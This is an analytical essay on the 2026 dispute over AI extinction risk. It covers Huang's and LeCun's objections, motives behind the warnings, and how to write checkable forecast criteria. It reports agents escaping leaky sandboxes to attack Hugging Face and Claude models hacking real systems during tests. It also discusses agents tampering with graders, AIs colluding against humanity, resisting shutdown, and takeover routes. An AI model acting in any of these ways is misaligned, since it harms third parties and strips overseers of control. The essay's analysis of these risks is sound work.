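Huang's main argument is that engineers make powerful technologies safe. In the conversation with Rogan, he gave the example of cars, which have much more powerful engines than they used to but are safer to drive because much of the added technology goes into brakes, traction control and handling. He thinks the same is happening with AI. He estimated that models had become about 100 times more capable in two years, and they were using that capacity to break questions down, do research and check how certain their answers were. As a result, they make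 things up less often. Product safety laws already exist, and a company that sells something dangerous is accountable for it.

Few of the people who are worried would disagree that the work is engineering. Hubinger's own team works on this problem, and he complains that there is no plan yet for superintelligence. But calling the problem engineering does not show that engineers will solve it in time, and they usually learned to build safe bridges, boilers and aircraft by studying the ones that failed.

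That is where the comparison is weakest. When Rogan asked whether defenders would always detect intruders in time, Huang said that some breaches would always happen and that everyone would learn from them. That works as long as people survive each breach. If an AI system permanently took control or killed everyone, there would be no second attempt. Huang would presumably answer that progress is gradual, so small failures will come first and give enough warning. He may be right. The break-in at Hugging Face did very little damage, and it frightened the industry into discussing new safeguards within weeks. But the value of such a warning depends on how much time people have to act on it, and Amodei fears that a far more dangerous swarm could appear within a year. Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast AI, unlike cars or bridges, can improve itself.

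Rogan also pointed out in the interview that Huang seemed to be defining safety as accuracy and good function, and Huang agreed that he meant a system that does what people expect. Accuracy is useful, but it doesn't determine what a system is trying to do, so more careful reasoning makes an AI safer only if its goals are the right ones. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to raise its score on a test, and the agent finds that it can do so by tampering with the program that marks the test. An agent that thinks harder and double-checks its work will also be better at tampering.

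Two of Huang's safeguards also fail to cover the cases that worry people most. He says firms should not release products that are not ready, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment and had not been sold to customers. The laws he relies on work mainly by making companies pay for damage afterwards. The threat of a lawsuit can deter a careless firm from causing a moderate accident, but it adds no deterrence against the worst accident, which would leave no court or plaintiff.

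His idea that AIs will keep each other in check is more promising because it doesn't depend on any single company getting everything right, but it works only if the systems have different faults. Developers train their models in similar ways on similar text, so several might go wrong together, or even strike a deal at humanity's expense. The argument has to rule out such a deal, which *AI 2027* depicts in the race ending of its fictional scenario.

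### The missing route to killing everyone

Marcus disputes the last step of the doom argument. Even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not simply be unplugged, he writes, somebody would still have to explain how this would lead to the complete annihilation of the human species, and he has never seen any of the argument's proponents do so with sophistication. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but found its account of the extinction weak and unconvincing. He thinks people who predict doom underrate human beings and know nothing about how wars work, although they are implicitly predicting the greatest war of all.

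Marcus could have taken this objection further. More than eight billion people are spread across every continent, and some are on remote islands, in submarines or in villages that strangers seldom visit. A disease that spreads by contact will miss some of them. Each further percent of the population would be harder to kill than the last, because the easiest people to reach die first and the survivors hide. An AI that killed its human workforce would also need another way to run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. All of this would take time and a lot of machinery, so the objection is especially strong against a date as close as 2030.

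In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that this would be immensely difficult, but could not rule it out. An AI would have to aim at extinction, get control of important physical systems, deceive people for long enough and keep itself running without human maintenance. These findings support Marcus's view of how hard the task is, but they don't justify a probability of zero.

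Yudkowsky has a well-known answer to people who ask for a specific route to extinction. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him, since predicting them would take a grandmaster's skill. By the same reasoning, people should expect to lose to a superintelligence even though they can't foresee how. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that humans would win, but a poor one to Marcus, because people could lose without dying out. The rules of chess define a win, and a grandmaster can achieve it without capturing every piece. A superintelligence that wanted control, energy and land might get all three and leave many people alive, as conquerors generally have.

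The worriers do have at least one fairly detailed route to extinction, in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and his colleagues deal with the problem of maintenance by putting the robot factories before the biological weapons. Readers can judge whether biology and industry could move so fast. But the order of events supports Marcus on timing, since extinction in mid-2030 requires superintelligence about two years earlier.

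Marcus's argument therefore lowers the probability of extinction, especially in the near term. It does much less to counter Christiano's warning about an irreversible loss of control, and very little to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because a disease that missed a billion people could still kill everyone else.

### Abilities, drives and the incidents of 2026

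The remaining argument about the machines themselves is that they lack the ability or the motive to cause the disaster that doom forecasts describe. The two claims have not held up equally well.

The two sides agree about AI's present abilities. Marcus says that AI is not yet superintelligent, Huang says that God AI does not exist, and even Coxon is not afraid of current systems. They disagree about what comes next. Huang's "galactic" timescale applies to a machine that is supreme in every field at once, from protein chemistry to physics. An AI that excelled at computer security and at improving AI could cause a great deal of trouble long before it met that standard, even if it knew nothing about most of biology. Huang was also speaking in January, and if Amodei is right that progress has sped up sharply since the summer, Huang's timescale should be reconsidered.

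In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a more careful argument about motive than Andreessen's toaster comparison. They argued that intelligence and the urge to dominate are separate. Humans have the urge because they descend from social animals whose rank affected how many offspring they left. A machine has no such ancestry, so making it more intelligent gives it no reason to want power. This is a good argument against the film scenario in which a computer becomes conscious and hates people.

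However, the usual doom argument does not depend on AI hating people or wanting to dominate them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot deliver the coffee if it is switched off, so a clever enough robot has a reason to keep people away from the switch. LeCun answers that engineers can build in limits, and that nobody would be foolish enough to build the robot without them. The question is again whether engineers can do this reliably, and the incidents of 2026 are the closest thing to evidence.

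LeCun blames those incidents on bad engineering. He told Forlini that the agents were supposed to be in sandboxes, "but the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". A sandbox is a sealed-off computer system where developers can run a program without letting it touch anything outside. LeCun also said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that many AI labs do not understand security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed people, calling the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of OpenAI management".

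Anthropic had incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) supports part of LeCun's reading. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found no sign that they tried to hide their actions. But it judged their behaviour misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems around them were real.

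These two accounts can both be true. A leaky sandbox explains how an agent got out, but not why it carried on after finding signs that it was attacking a real company. A human security tester who found the same signs would normally stop and call someone. LeCun's phrase "exactly what they've been asked to do" fits Anthropic's cases fairly well, because the models were pursuing the task people had set. It fits the Hugging Face attack badly if Amodei was right that those agents strayed well beyond their task.

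The incidents show that current agents sometimes pursue a goal past the point where their developers wanted them to stop, as Russell's coffee robot does. They do not show an urge to dominate, and LeCun can fairly claim that better sandboxes would have prevented the damage. They support the worriers' account only mildly, because someone who shared LeCun's low opinion of the labs' security would also have expected break-ins of this kind. If LeCun is right, the incidents should become rare once companies fix their test environments, but if the worriers are right, more capable models should keep finding gaps in environments that competent people have built.

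### Whether the warnings do harm

Huang and LeCun also object to the effects of the warnings. Huang told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger, and that an overreaction could weaken America's position. LeCun said Amodei and Altman's warnings that AI could kill people were "incredibly destructive for everybody" and the worst marketing campaign imaginable. He also thinks that fear leads people at the labs to make bad decisions. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work might cause serious harm. Andreessen was concerned about the patients and accident victims whom AI would have saved if it had not been delayed.

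These harms are real, and some people already suffer them. But the critics disagree about how the fear affects investment. Huang says it drives investment away, including investment in safety. Marcus says a decade of doomer talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time someone shouts that AI will kill everyone. He regards that concentration of power as a serious danger in itself. The record of the past few years fits Marcus's view better, since Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world while the warnings were growing louder. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, though, and Huang could still be right about money for safety work even if money for AI in general is plentiful.

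Any harm the warnings may do has no bearing on whether they are true. A fire alarm in a crowded theatre can injure people whether or not there is a fire. Huang's claim that fear is the *greater* danger depends on an assumption about how likely extinction is. At a 1% chance, the expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the 8.3 billion people alive) is about 83 million, and it is hard to imagine slow adoption of AI doing as much harm as that. At one chance in a million, it is about 8,300, and Huang could easily be right. He has to assume that the risk is negligible before he can say that fear is worse, so he cannot use the harm done by fear to show that the risk is negligible.

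He had also told Rogan in December why it is good that some people worry. Humanity has always paid close attention to new technologies, he said, and if history is any guide, that attention ends up making them safer.

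## The charge that the warnings are self-interested

Nine months after that conversation, Huang told CBS it made no sense for the people building AI to stir up fear of it, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", as Hong reports. He said he did not know what the reasons were, although he has suggested several. In July he had proposed vanity, saying that theorising about science-fiction outcomes "makes them sound smart", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’*. Most of the other motives that he and others have suggested involve money.

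### Fear as a way to sell

One theory is that a company shows off its product's power by calling it dangerous. Customers may infer that software capable of wiping out humanity can also handle routine business tasks. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that existential risk already serves as marketing for Anthropic. He found the timing suspicious because Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate, a company report on misuse of Claude and Amodei's essay came within days of one another.

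Internal plans to use the warnings as publicity would be good evidence for this theory, as would executives sounding frightened in public but relaxed in private. Nobody in the dispute has produced such plans, and Coxon described people doing the opposite, sounding calmer in the press than among colleagues. The timing is weak evidence, because Hubinger was replying to Coxon and a sincerely worried chief executive would also choose to publish during a week of public alarm.

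There is better evidence that a reputation for caution attracts staff and customers. In *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*, Landymore reports that after Amodei warned in 2025 about the loss of white-collar jobs, Huang said Amodei was trying to make Anthropic look like the only company responsible enough to build AI. Amodei's own account partly supports Huang. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew of some responsible practice of the company's, and that customers sometimes respond the same way. He regards this as a way to improve the whole industry, because rivals copy whatever attracts good staff. It also means that Anthropic gains when the public cares about safety.

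Huang made a narrower accusation at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September. He said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He named no product in the remarks Axios quotes. Even a launch soon afterwards would not prove much, because companies release security tools both when a threat is growing and when they have exaggerated one. His accusation would have stronger support if outside investigators looked for the advertised threat and could not find it. But the break-in at Hugging Face did happen, and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated it. The accusation applies only to warnings about hacking, because no company sells protection against extinction.

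### Rules that would hurt rivals

Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulations to their own advantage. Testing and paperwork can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes this accusation in its headline, which describes Amodei's fears as "conveniently" crushing his competition.

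The dispute had been building since June, when Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. He wanted the government to require tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of locking in Anthropic's dominance. In August David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, attacked the idea of "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the offices that issue American driving licences). According to Fortune (2026), he said it would leave models waiting in line for approval and handicap the United States against China. Amodei replied that his critics should complain that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

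The rules Amodei proposes would mostly not burden start-ups, which counts against the charge that he wants to shut them out. Lawfare, a legal and policy site, notes that he repeatedly asks lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier.

Amodei's proposals could still protect Anthropic from its large rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that every proposal in Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic. The plan would require every frontier company to do testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also thinks Anthropic is winning the race, so a limit on everyone's speed might preserve its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a speed limit would most restrict whichever company could otherwise go fastest, so the plan has a downside for Anthropic too.

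Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside Anthropic would restrain it. He asks who would pay them, and expects that if they earned a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Bank supervisors have power, he writes, because the government requires banks to admit them. His argument is a good reason to make the evaluators independent by law, whatever Amodei's motives are.

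At Stanford in November, Coxon also accused the companies of giving only "lip service" to slowing down so that worried employees do not leave, according to Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*. He wants governments to limit training to 5% of AI computing power and an international agency to monitor the chips. Unlike Huang, who doubts that the companies are afraid, Coxon believes their fear is real but doubts their commitment to slowing down.

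### Relief from existing law

Huang told CBS viewers to read between the lines, saying the executives were "not asking for more laws" but "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have".

The first half of this is wrong about Amodei, who had asked for mandatory testing three months earlier. In November he then outlined legislation that would include audits and speed limits. The second half has some merit, because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to compete less hard, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly could look like one. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let the companies hold safety talks.

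Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. On 18 September, two days before CBS broadcast the interview with Huang, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, in a federal court in California. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that the companies had agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

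According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually or asking the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself warned that AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between the companies control its safety.

A company would therefore need legal protection whether it sincerely wanted to coordinate on safety or wanted an excuse to compete less. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to structure the talks. Altman has said that safety work does not have to wait for a waiver, which weakens the case that the companies need one. The terms of a waiver would be the best evidence of what the companies want. One limited to safety tests, with officials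 present and minutes published, would be little use to a cartel, whereas one that covered prices or release dates would support Huang's suspicion.

### Drawing attention away from present harms

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives believe. She does not try to work out whether they are sincere. The September warnings came as opposition to data centres was growing and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

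To show that the warnings distract people, a critic would need evidence that attention to those harms fell as the alarm rose, or that companies talked about extinction to avoid questions about them. Lennard shows that the timing was convenient, but doesn't show either of these. Anthropic's June proposals also included wage insurance and a larger social safety net to deal with economic disruption. Coxon's remark to the Stanford audience that most of the public opposes AI for the wrong reasons, such as climate change, fits her worry better. Someone who thinks everybody may die soon will naturally rank other problems lower, so even sincere warnings could draw attention away from them.

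### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

In October 2026 Alexander called all such stories "clearly false", whether about hype, distraction or regulatory capture. He co-wrote *AI 2027* and so has a stake in the debate, but his evidence is mostly public.

He argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are as worried as those who work there. Besides the survey by Grace and colleagues, he cites Hinton, Bengio and people who left AI companies to warn about them. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

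This refutes the idea that the companies invented the fear. It does not quite show that outsiders and insiders are equally worried, because Alexander does not compare similar samples of the two groups. People who resign over a danger are bound to be worried about it, and Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Some outside experts also have indirect ties to the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, whose next wave of money depends on two AI companies listing their shares. Such groups therefore have a reason to want high share prices, and so to avoid frightening investors, but they also have a reason to keep donors concerned about AI. Neither kind of tie applies to most of the academics in the survey.

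Alexander's second argument is historical. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he debated the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a 62-page discussion with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped to get AI developers to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI developers might avert a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they would raise more money and win.

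The 2013 discussion is the best evidence for Amodei's sincerity, since nobody could have written it to promote a company founded years later. Altman's 2015 warning also came before OpenAI existed, though he has since changed his mind about regulation. Still, people can come to benefit from beliefs they have long held. The record shows where Amodei's fear came from, but not why he chose to publish in a particular week or support a particular set of rules.

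Finally, Alexander says that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events in September support him if the aim was to raise share prices or win quick favours from Washington. AI shares fell, subscribers sued, Trump rejected the slowdown, and the dispute reached Anthropic's planned stock market listing, according to Constantin. The companies later made some progress when a White House accord on superintelligence advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Companies sometimes misjudge their own interests, so they could still have had a bad plan, but its flaws make a plot less likely. Alexander's case against a plot is convincing as a whole.

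It is less effective against critics who allege no plot. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he is not worried enough to delay going public. Amodei replies that a careful company can influence others to adopt safer practices, and that it has more influence when it is in the lead. On that theory, even a very frightened person would raise money and try to win. The theory is also convenient for Amodei, because it makes Anthropic's success part of the remedy. He says the company has often given up revenue or some of its lead for the sake of its mission, and outsiders could test this by checking how much it gave up.

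### What Coxon gave up

The charge of a profit motive is weakest against Coxon. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He did not say how much the shares were worth, but Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars.

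Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. He could profit if his warning made AI look more valuable, but he would probably lose money if it led to the strict limits he wants. He also became famous, which some people value more than money. The sacrifice is still good evidence that he means what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right, because people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

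### The critics' interests

Huang has at least as much money at stake as the people he accuses. Nvidia was worth nearly $5 trillion in January, and it sells more chips when AI grows quickly and governments leave it alone. He made the connection himself that month, complaining that doomer messages lead to policy that "may affect the industry in some way". Coxon told his Stanford audience that Huang and Sacks "only say things that benefit their stock price". The word "only" is unfair to Huang, who has also told companies to pace themselves if they feel out of control. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is "talking his own book", meaning he praises what he has money in, but is also "genuinely a techno-optimist".

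Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its chips. If fear made customers want more AI, Huang would profit from it too and would have little reason to object. His complaints make more commercial sense if he expects the warnings to reduce demand or lead to regulation, and in that case the warnings are a poor way for AI companies to advertise.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is worth about $3 billion, according to Alexander. It is betting on "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and LeCun has long argued that the large language models sold by OpenAI and Anthropic are a dead end. He gains if investors conclude that those companies build their systems badly. But he was already dismissing fears of AI takeover in 2019, years before he founded AMI Labs. LeCun therefore passes the same test that clears Amodei of inventing his views for profit, although he worked for Meta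 at the time.

The accusations of bad faith may also have organised support. Johnston's (2026) advocacy newsletter article, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the story that AI safety is a "psyop", and that they have their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated. He concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings and deserve scepticism.

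### How much motive should count

A motive matters because it changes how often someone would give a false warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. An executive with nothing to gain would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real (a likelihood ratio of 3), so it should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 25%. An executive who profits from fear might warn 80% of the time even if the danger were not real. The ratio would then be about 1.1, and the estimate would rise only to 11%.

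If the person giving a warning would give it regardless of the facts, the estimate stays at 10%, because the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. Even if Huang were right about everybody's ulterior motives, he would have shown only that people should ignore the warnings, and he would still need other grounds for his 0%. The same reasoning applies to his critics. If Huang would have reassured the public in any case, his reassurance is not evidence that the risk is low, but it is not evidence that the risk is high either.

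Motive also matters less when people can check a claim. A reader can follow Marcus's argument about the missing route to extinction without trusting him, but has to take Amodei's word for much of what happens inside Anthropic. Hubinger's 10% and Huang's 0% depend heavily on personal judgement, so it is reasonable to give both less weight because of the speakers' interests. But Amodei's warning that AI agents could take over the internet by September 2027 is right or wrong regardless of what he stood to gain by making it.

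## How to turn a public statement into a checkable prediction

A judge ruling on that warning in September 2027 would have to know what counts as taking over the internet. Three days after Amodei published his essay, Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, said the useful question is what "take over" means operationally (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). Amodei had given few specifics, and most of the other people in the dispute had given fewer. Someone has to specify these details before the outcome is known, because a judge who fills them in afterward can make almost anyone right or wrong.

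### The steps in order

The first step is to find the speaker's exact words and their date. The usual error is to start from a summary. In the sentences that Hong quotes, Huang said that 2030 was "not going to be the end of the world" and put the chance at 0%, without mentioning AI or extinction. The summary line of *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) changes this to a 0% chance that AI will end the world by 2030, which adds a cause and includes the years before 2030. Dates can also shift. Zeteo reproduces the posts by Coxon and Hubinger with time stamps from the early hours of 9 September, although Coxon resigned on the 8th. Time zones probably explain the difference.

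The judge then decides whether the speaker is making a forecast or reporting what other people think. It is easy to mistake a report for a forecast, as many newsrooms did with Coxon.

The next step is to define the outcome with a threshold that a stranger could apply. People often leave the speaker's vague word in place. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) is a draft question whose whole description is a link to CNN's story about the Yale poll. It has no rule for how many millions must die or how large AI's part must be. Even a precise threshold can be impossible to apply. Jhrosenberg, writing for a team of forecasting researchers on a web forum, gave their definition of an "unrecoverable collapse". One version was a world economy that stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years, which no judge could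 ever check.

A deadline needs a day and a time zone, because "by 2030" may or may not include 2030 itself. Even careful question writers can be inconsistent about this. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) wrote 75 questions after interviewing 21 experts on AI and other extinction risks and three superforecasters (people with outstanding records at forecasting). One question, about economic growth, uses "by the end of 2030" in one half and "by 2030" in the other. Some deadlines also depend on another event. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, needs a date for AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Metaculus scheduled the ruling for 1 January 2036, which allows the full five years only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030.

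If the statement has no probability, the judge should ask the speaker for one rather than infer a number from a word such as "could" or use somebody else's estimate. The judge also shouldn't infer a probability from criticism of a forecast. As Dina pointed out, Huang's earlier remark that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science was a claim about evidence. A person can think a forecast is badly supported and still give it a 2% chance of coming true.

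The written prediction also has to include any conditions, because people tend to discover them only after the date has passed. It has to say what happens if a condition isn't met, too. Normally the forecast is then void, neither right nor wrong.

Last, the criteria name who decides and on what evidence. An official statistic is best, and a panel is usually acceptable. One question by McCaslin and colleagues depends on whether a single researcher, Joe Carlsmith, declares himself at least 90% confident that a certain kind of AI exists, though they provided a panel in case he was unavailable. The judge also needs a third verdict, "undecided", in case the evidence never appears. Writing such criteria takes a lot of work, which McCaslin and colleagues named as the main drawback of their method, and they left several of their experts' suggestions unfinished.

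### Coxon's report about his colleagues

Coxon described what "the people building AI" believe, which a survey can test. He can't have meant all of them, and Marcus reads the post as testimony that such thinking is common at the companies but presumably not universal. A fair threshold is that more than half of the technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, where Coxon worked, hold the belief.

A claim that something "could" happen is harder to check, because it fits any probability above zero. Reading "could" as a probability of at least 1% is arbitrary, but it distinguishes outcomes the speaker is worried about from those that are only logically possible.

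Coxon's date could mean the last day of 2029 or the last day of 2030, and he did not always use it. According to Marcus, Coxon told CNN that humanity might not be here in five years, which would mean September 2031. The last day of 2030 is a better choice than the last day of 2029 because it can only help him. Anyone who gives his prediction a 1% chance of coming true by the end of 2029 must give it at least that chance by the end of 2030, so he could not blame an unfavorable survey result on the choice between the two dates.

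McCaslin and colleagues wrote a question of this type. They plan to survey the heads of the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the nonprofit ARC in 2030, asking how likely it is that advanced AI, if trained that day with existing techniques, would lead to extinction within 20 years. The question resolves yes if their median estimate is above 50%. The expert who proposed the idea had suggested a 95% threshold and no time limit, so making the claim checkable changed it a good deal. Safety leads would be the wrong group to ask about Coxon's statement, since many of them took the job because they were worried.

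The survey's wording must be fixed too. On Manifold, a site where users write questions and bet on them mostly with play money, one question depends on the surveys by Grace and colleagues. The creator of Manifold (2024) later had to announce which year's survey would count, and a trader then pointed out that those surveys ask the question in several ways. Criteria for Coxon's statement could read:

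> An outside polling firm draws a random sample of research and engineering staff who worked at OpenAI or Anthropic on 8 September 2026. It asks them confidentially, before 31 March 2027, for the probability that AI will cause the death of every human being by the end of 31 December 2030. The statement is true if at least 56% of those who reply give a probability of 1% or more, and false if at most 44% do. It is undecided if that share falls between 44% and 56%, if fewer than 300 people reply, or if fewer than 60% of the sample reply.

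The gap between 44% and 56% allows for sampling error, which is about six percentage points with 300 replies. The minimum response rate guards against a survey that only frightened people answer. A remaining weakness is that staff may have changed their minds since September, perhaps because of Coxon.

### Hubinger's 10%

Hubinger spoke for himself, and "kill all humans" describes a very clear outcome. Even so, McCaslin and colleagues define extinction as a population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause, and the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* uses the same number. This seems sensible, because if AI killed everyone except 300 people on a remote island, it would be perverse to rule that the feared event had not happened.

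His figure of "more than 10%" has no upper end, so a judge should ask him for a single number and how much of it falls before the end of 2030. He also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He did not add the condition "unless we find one", so his figure presumably already includes the chance that somebody will.

> The event happens if, by the end of 9 September 2036 (UTC), fewer than 5,000 humans are alive and most of the deaths would not have occurred without an AI system's actions or output, whether or not a person directed the system. The forecast is "more than 10%", recorded as 10% unless Hubinger supplies a figure by 31 March 2027. Hubinger and a critic each name one judge, and those two judges name a third. The judges rule by the end of 2036.

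These criteria are obviously flawed, because if three judges can meet and publish a ruling, that alone more or less shows that the predicted catastrophe hasn't happened.

### Amodei's six to twelve months

Amodei hedged his sentence, calling it his "worry" that a swarm "could be capable of" the takeover. The Associated Press paraphrased this as "might be able to". Evaluators can test for the capability that "able" refers to without waiting for a disaster, but only Amodei can supply the probability that "might" stands for.

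Whether Amodei's prediction is right depends mostly on what counts as taking over the internet. Dhamani told Sabin that taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible because it runs across so many separate networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by breaking into a few widely used software suppliers. Amodei is almost certainly wrong if "take over" means controlling every device, but he may already have been right when he wrote the essay if it means causing billions of dollars in damage. Lasting control of half the machines is a reasonable threshold between the two.

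Amodei was writing about a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face but about as badly aligned. A test of capability doesn't need badly aligned agents, since evaluators can order the agents to attack. But the test should limit their computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that ordinary botnets run cheaply on the devices they hijack, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing power that somebody has to pay for and may be able to cut off. A test with unlimited free computing would leave out that constraint.

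The Associated Press also added an "unless", about safeguards, that Amodei did not attach to the first twelve months. Anyone who wants to keep it has to list the safeguards. For example, the forecast could be void if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all admitted outside evaluators by 12 March 2027. Otherwise any new safety measure could excuse a quiet year. Without that condition, the criteria are:

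> The warning is true if, by the end of 12 September 2027 (UTC), a swarm of AI agents working without human help seizes at least half of a sealed test network and holds it for 30 days against professional defenders. The network has at least 10,000 machines and copies the public internet's mix of devices, software and defences. The warning is also true if a real AI-run botnet holds 100 million devices for 30 days. It is false if there is no such botnet and the strongest swarms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all fail tests that finish in the last month before the deadline. Otherwise it is undecided. Amodei and a sceptical security expert each name a judge, and those two name a third. The judges limit the swarm's computing power in advance.

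A success before March 2027 counts, because it would be odd to judge a six-month warning wrong because the danger arrived in five months. One hundred million devices is about 170 times the size of Mirai, the botnet that disrupted Twitter and Netflix in 2016. If nobody builds the test network, the most likely verdict is "undecided".

### Huang's 0%

The criteria for judging Huang's statement should name AI as the cause, because CBS was interviewing him about AI warnings. Taken literally, his words would also be wrong if an asteroid destroyed the Earth in 2030. The criteria should cover the whole period from the broadcast to the end of 2030.

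"The end of the world" could mean extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Extinction is the safer reading, because Coxon had written about extinction and because ruling it out is a more modest claim than ruling out collapse. Huang's "0%" could be exact, which would mean that no evidence could ever change his mind, or rounded, which would cover anything below 0.5%. People who say "0%" on television are usually rounding or being emphatic, so he deserves a chance to say which he meant.

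> The event happens if, between 20 September 2026 and the end of 31 December 2030 (UTC), the human population falls below 5,000 and AI is the cause, by the same test as for Hubinger's forecast. The forecast is recorded as exactly 0% unless Huang supplies another figure by 31 March 2027. Huang and a critic each name one judge, and those two judges name a third. The judges rule by 31 March 2031.

The two men's criteria now use the same definition, so a judge could ask each man for a probability for the other's deadline. If Hubinger answered 1% for 2030 and Huang answered 5% for 2036, much of their disagreement would disappear.

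### How forecasting platforms word their questions

The platforms have faced the same choices, and their users have found some strange gaps. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths to occur in less than three months, so a disease that took a year to kill a tenth of humanity might not qualify. Read literally, "before 2030" ends on 31 December 2029, so the extinction in the race ending of *AI 2027*, set in mid-2030, would come too late.

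In a prediction about AI harm, the cause is harder to specify than the date. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which has answers running to 2030, counts each death as $10 million and covers incidents that would not have happened without the AI. That test becomes easier to meet every year, as more of the systems that can fail use AI. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* uses a narrower test, requiring the AI to be the primary cause, roughly in the sense of legal or moral fault. A collapsed bridge would count if an AI had designed it and no human had reviewed the design. But people disagree about fault. The Treasury secretary blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in, and on that view the AI would not have been the primary cause.

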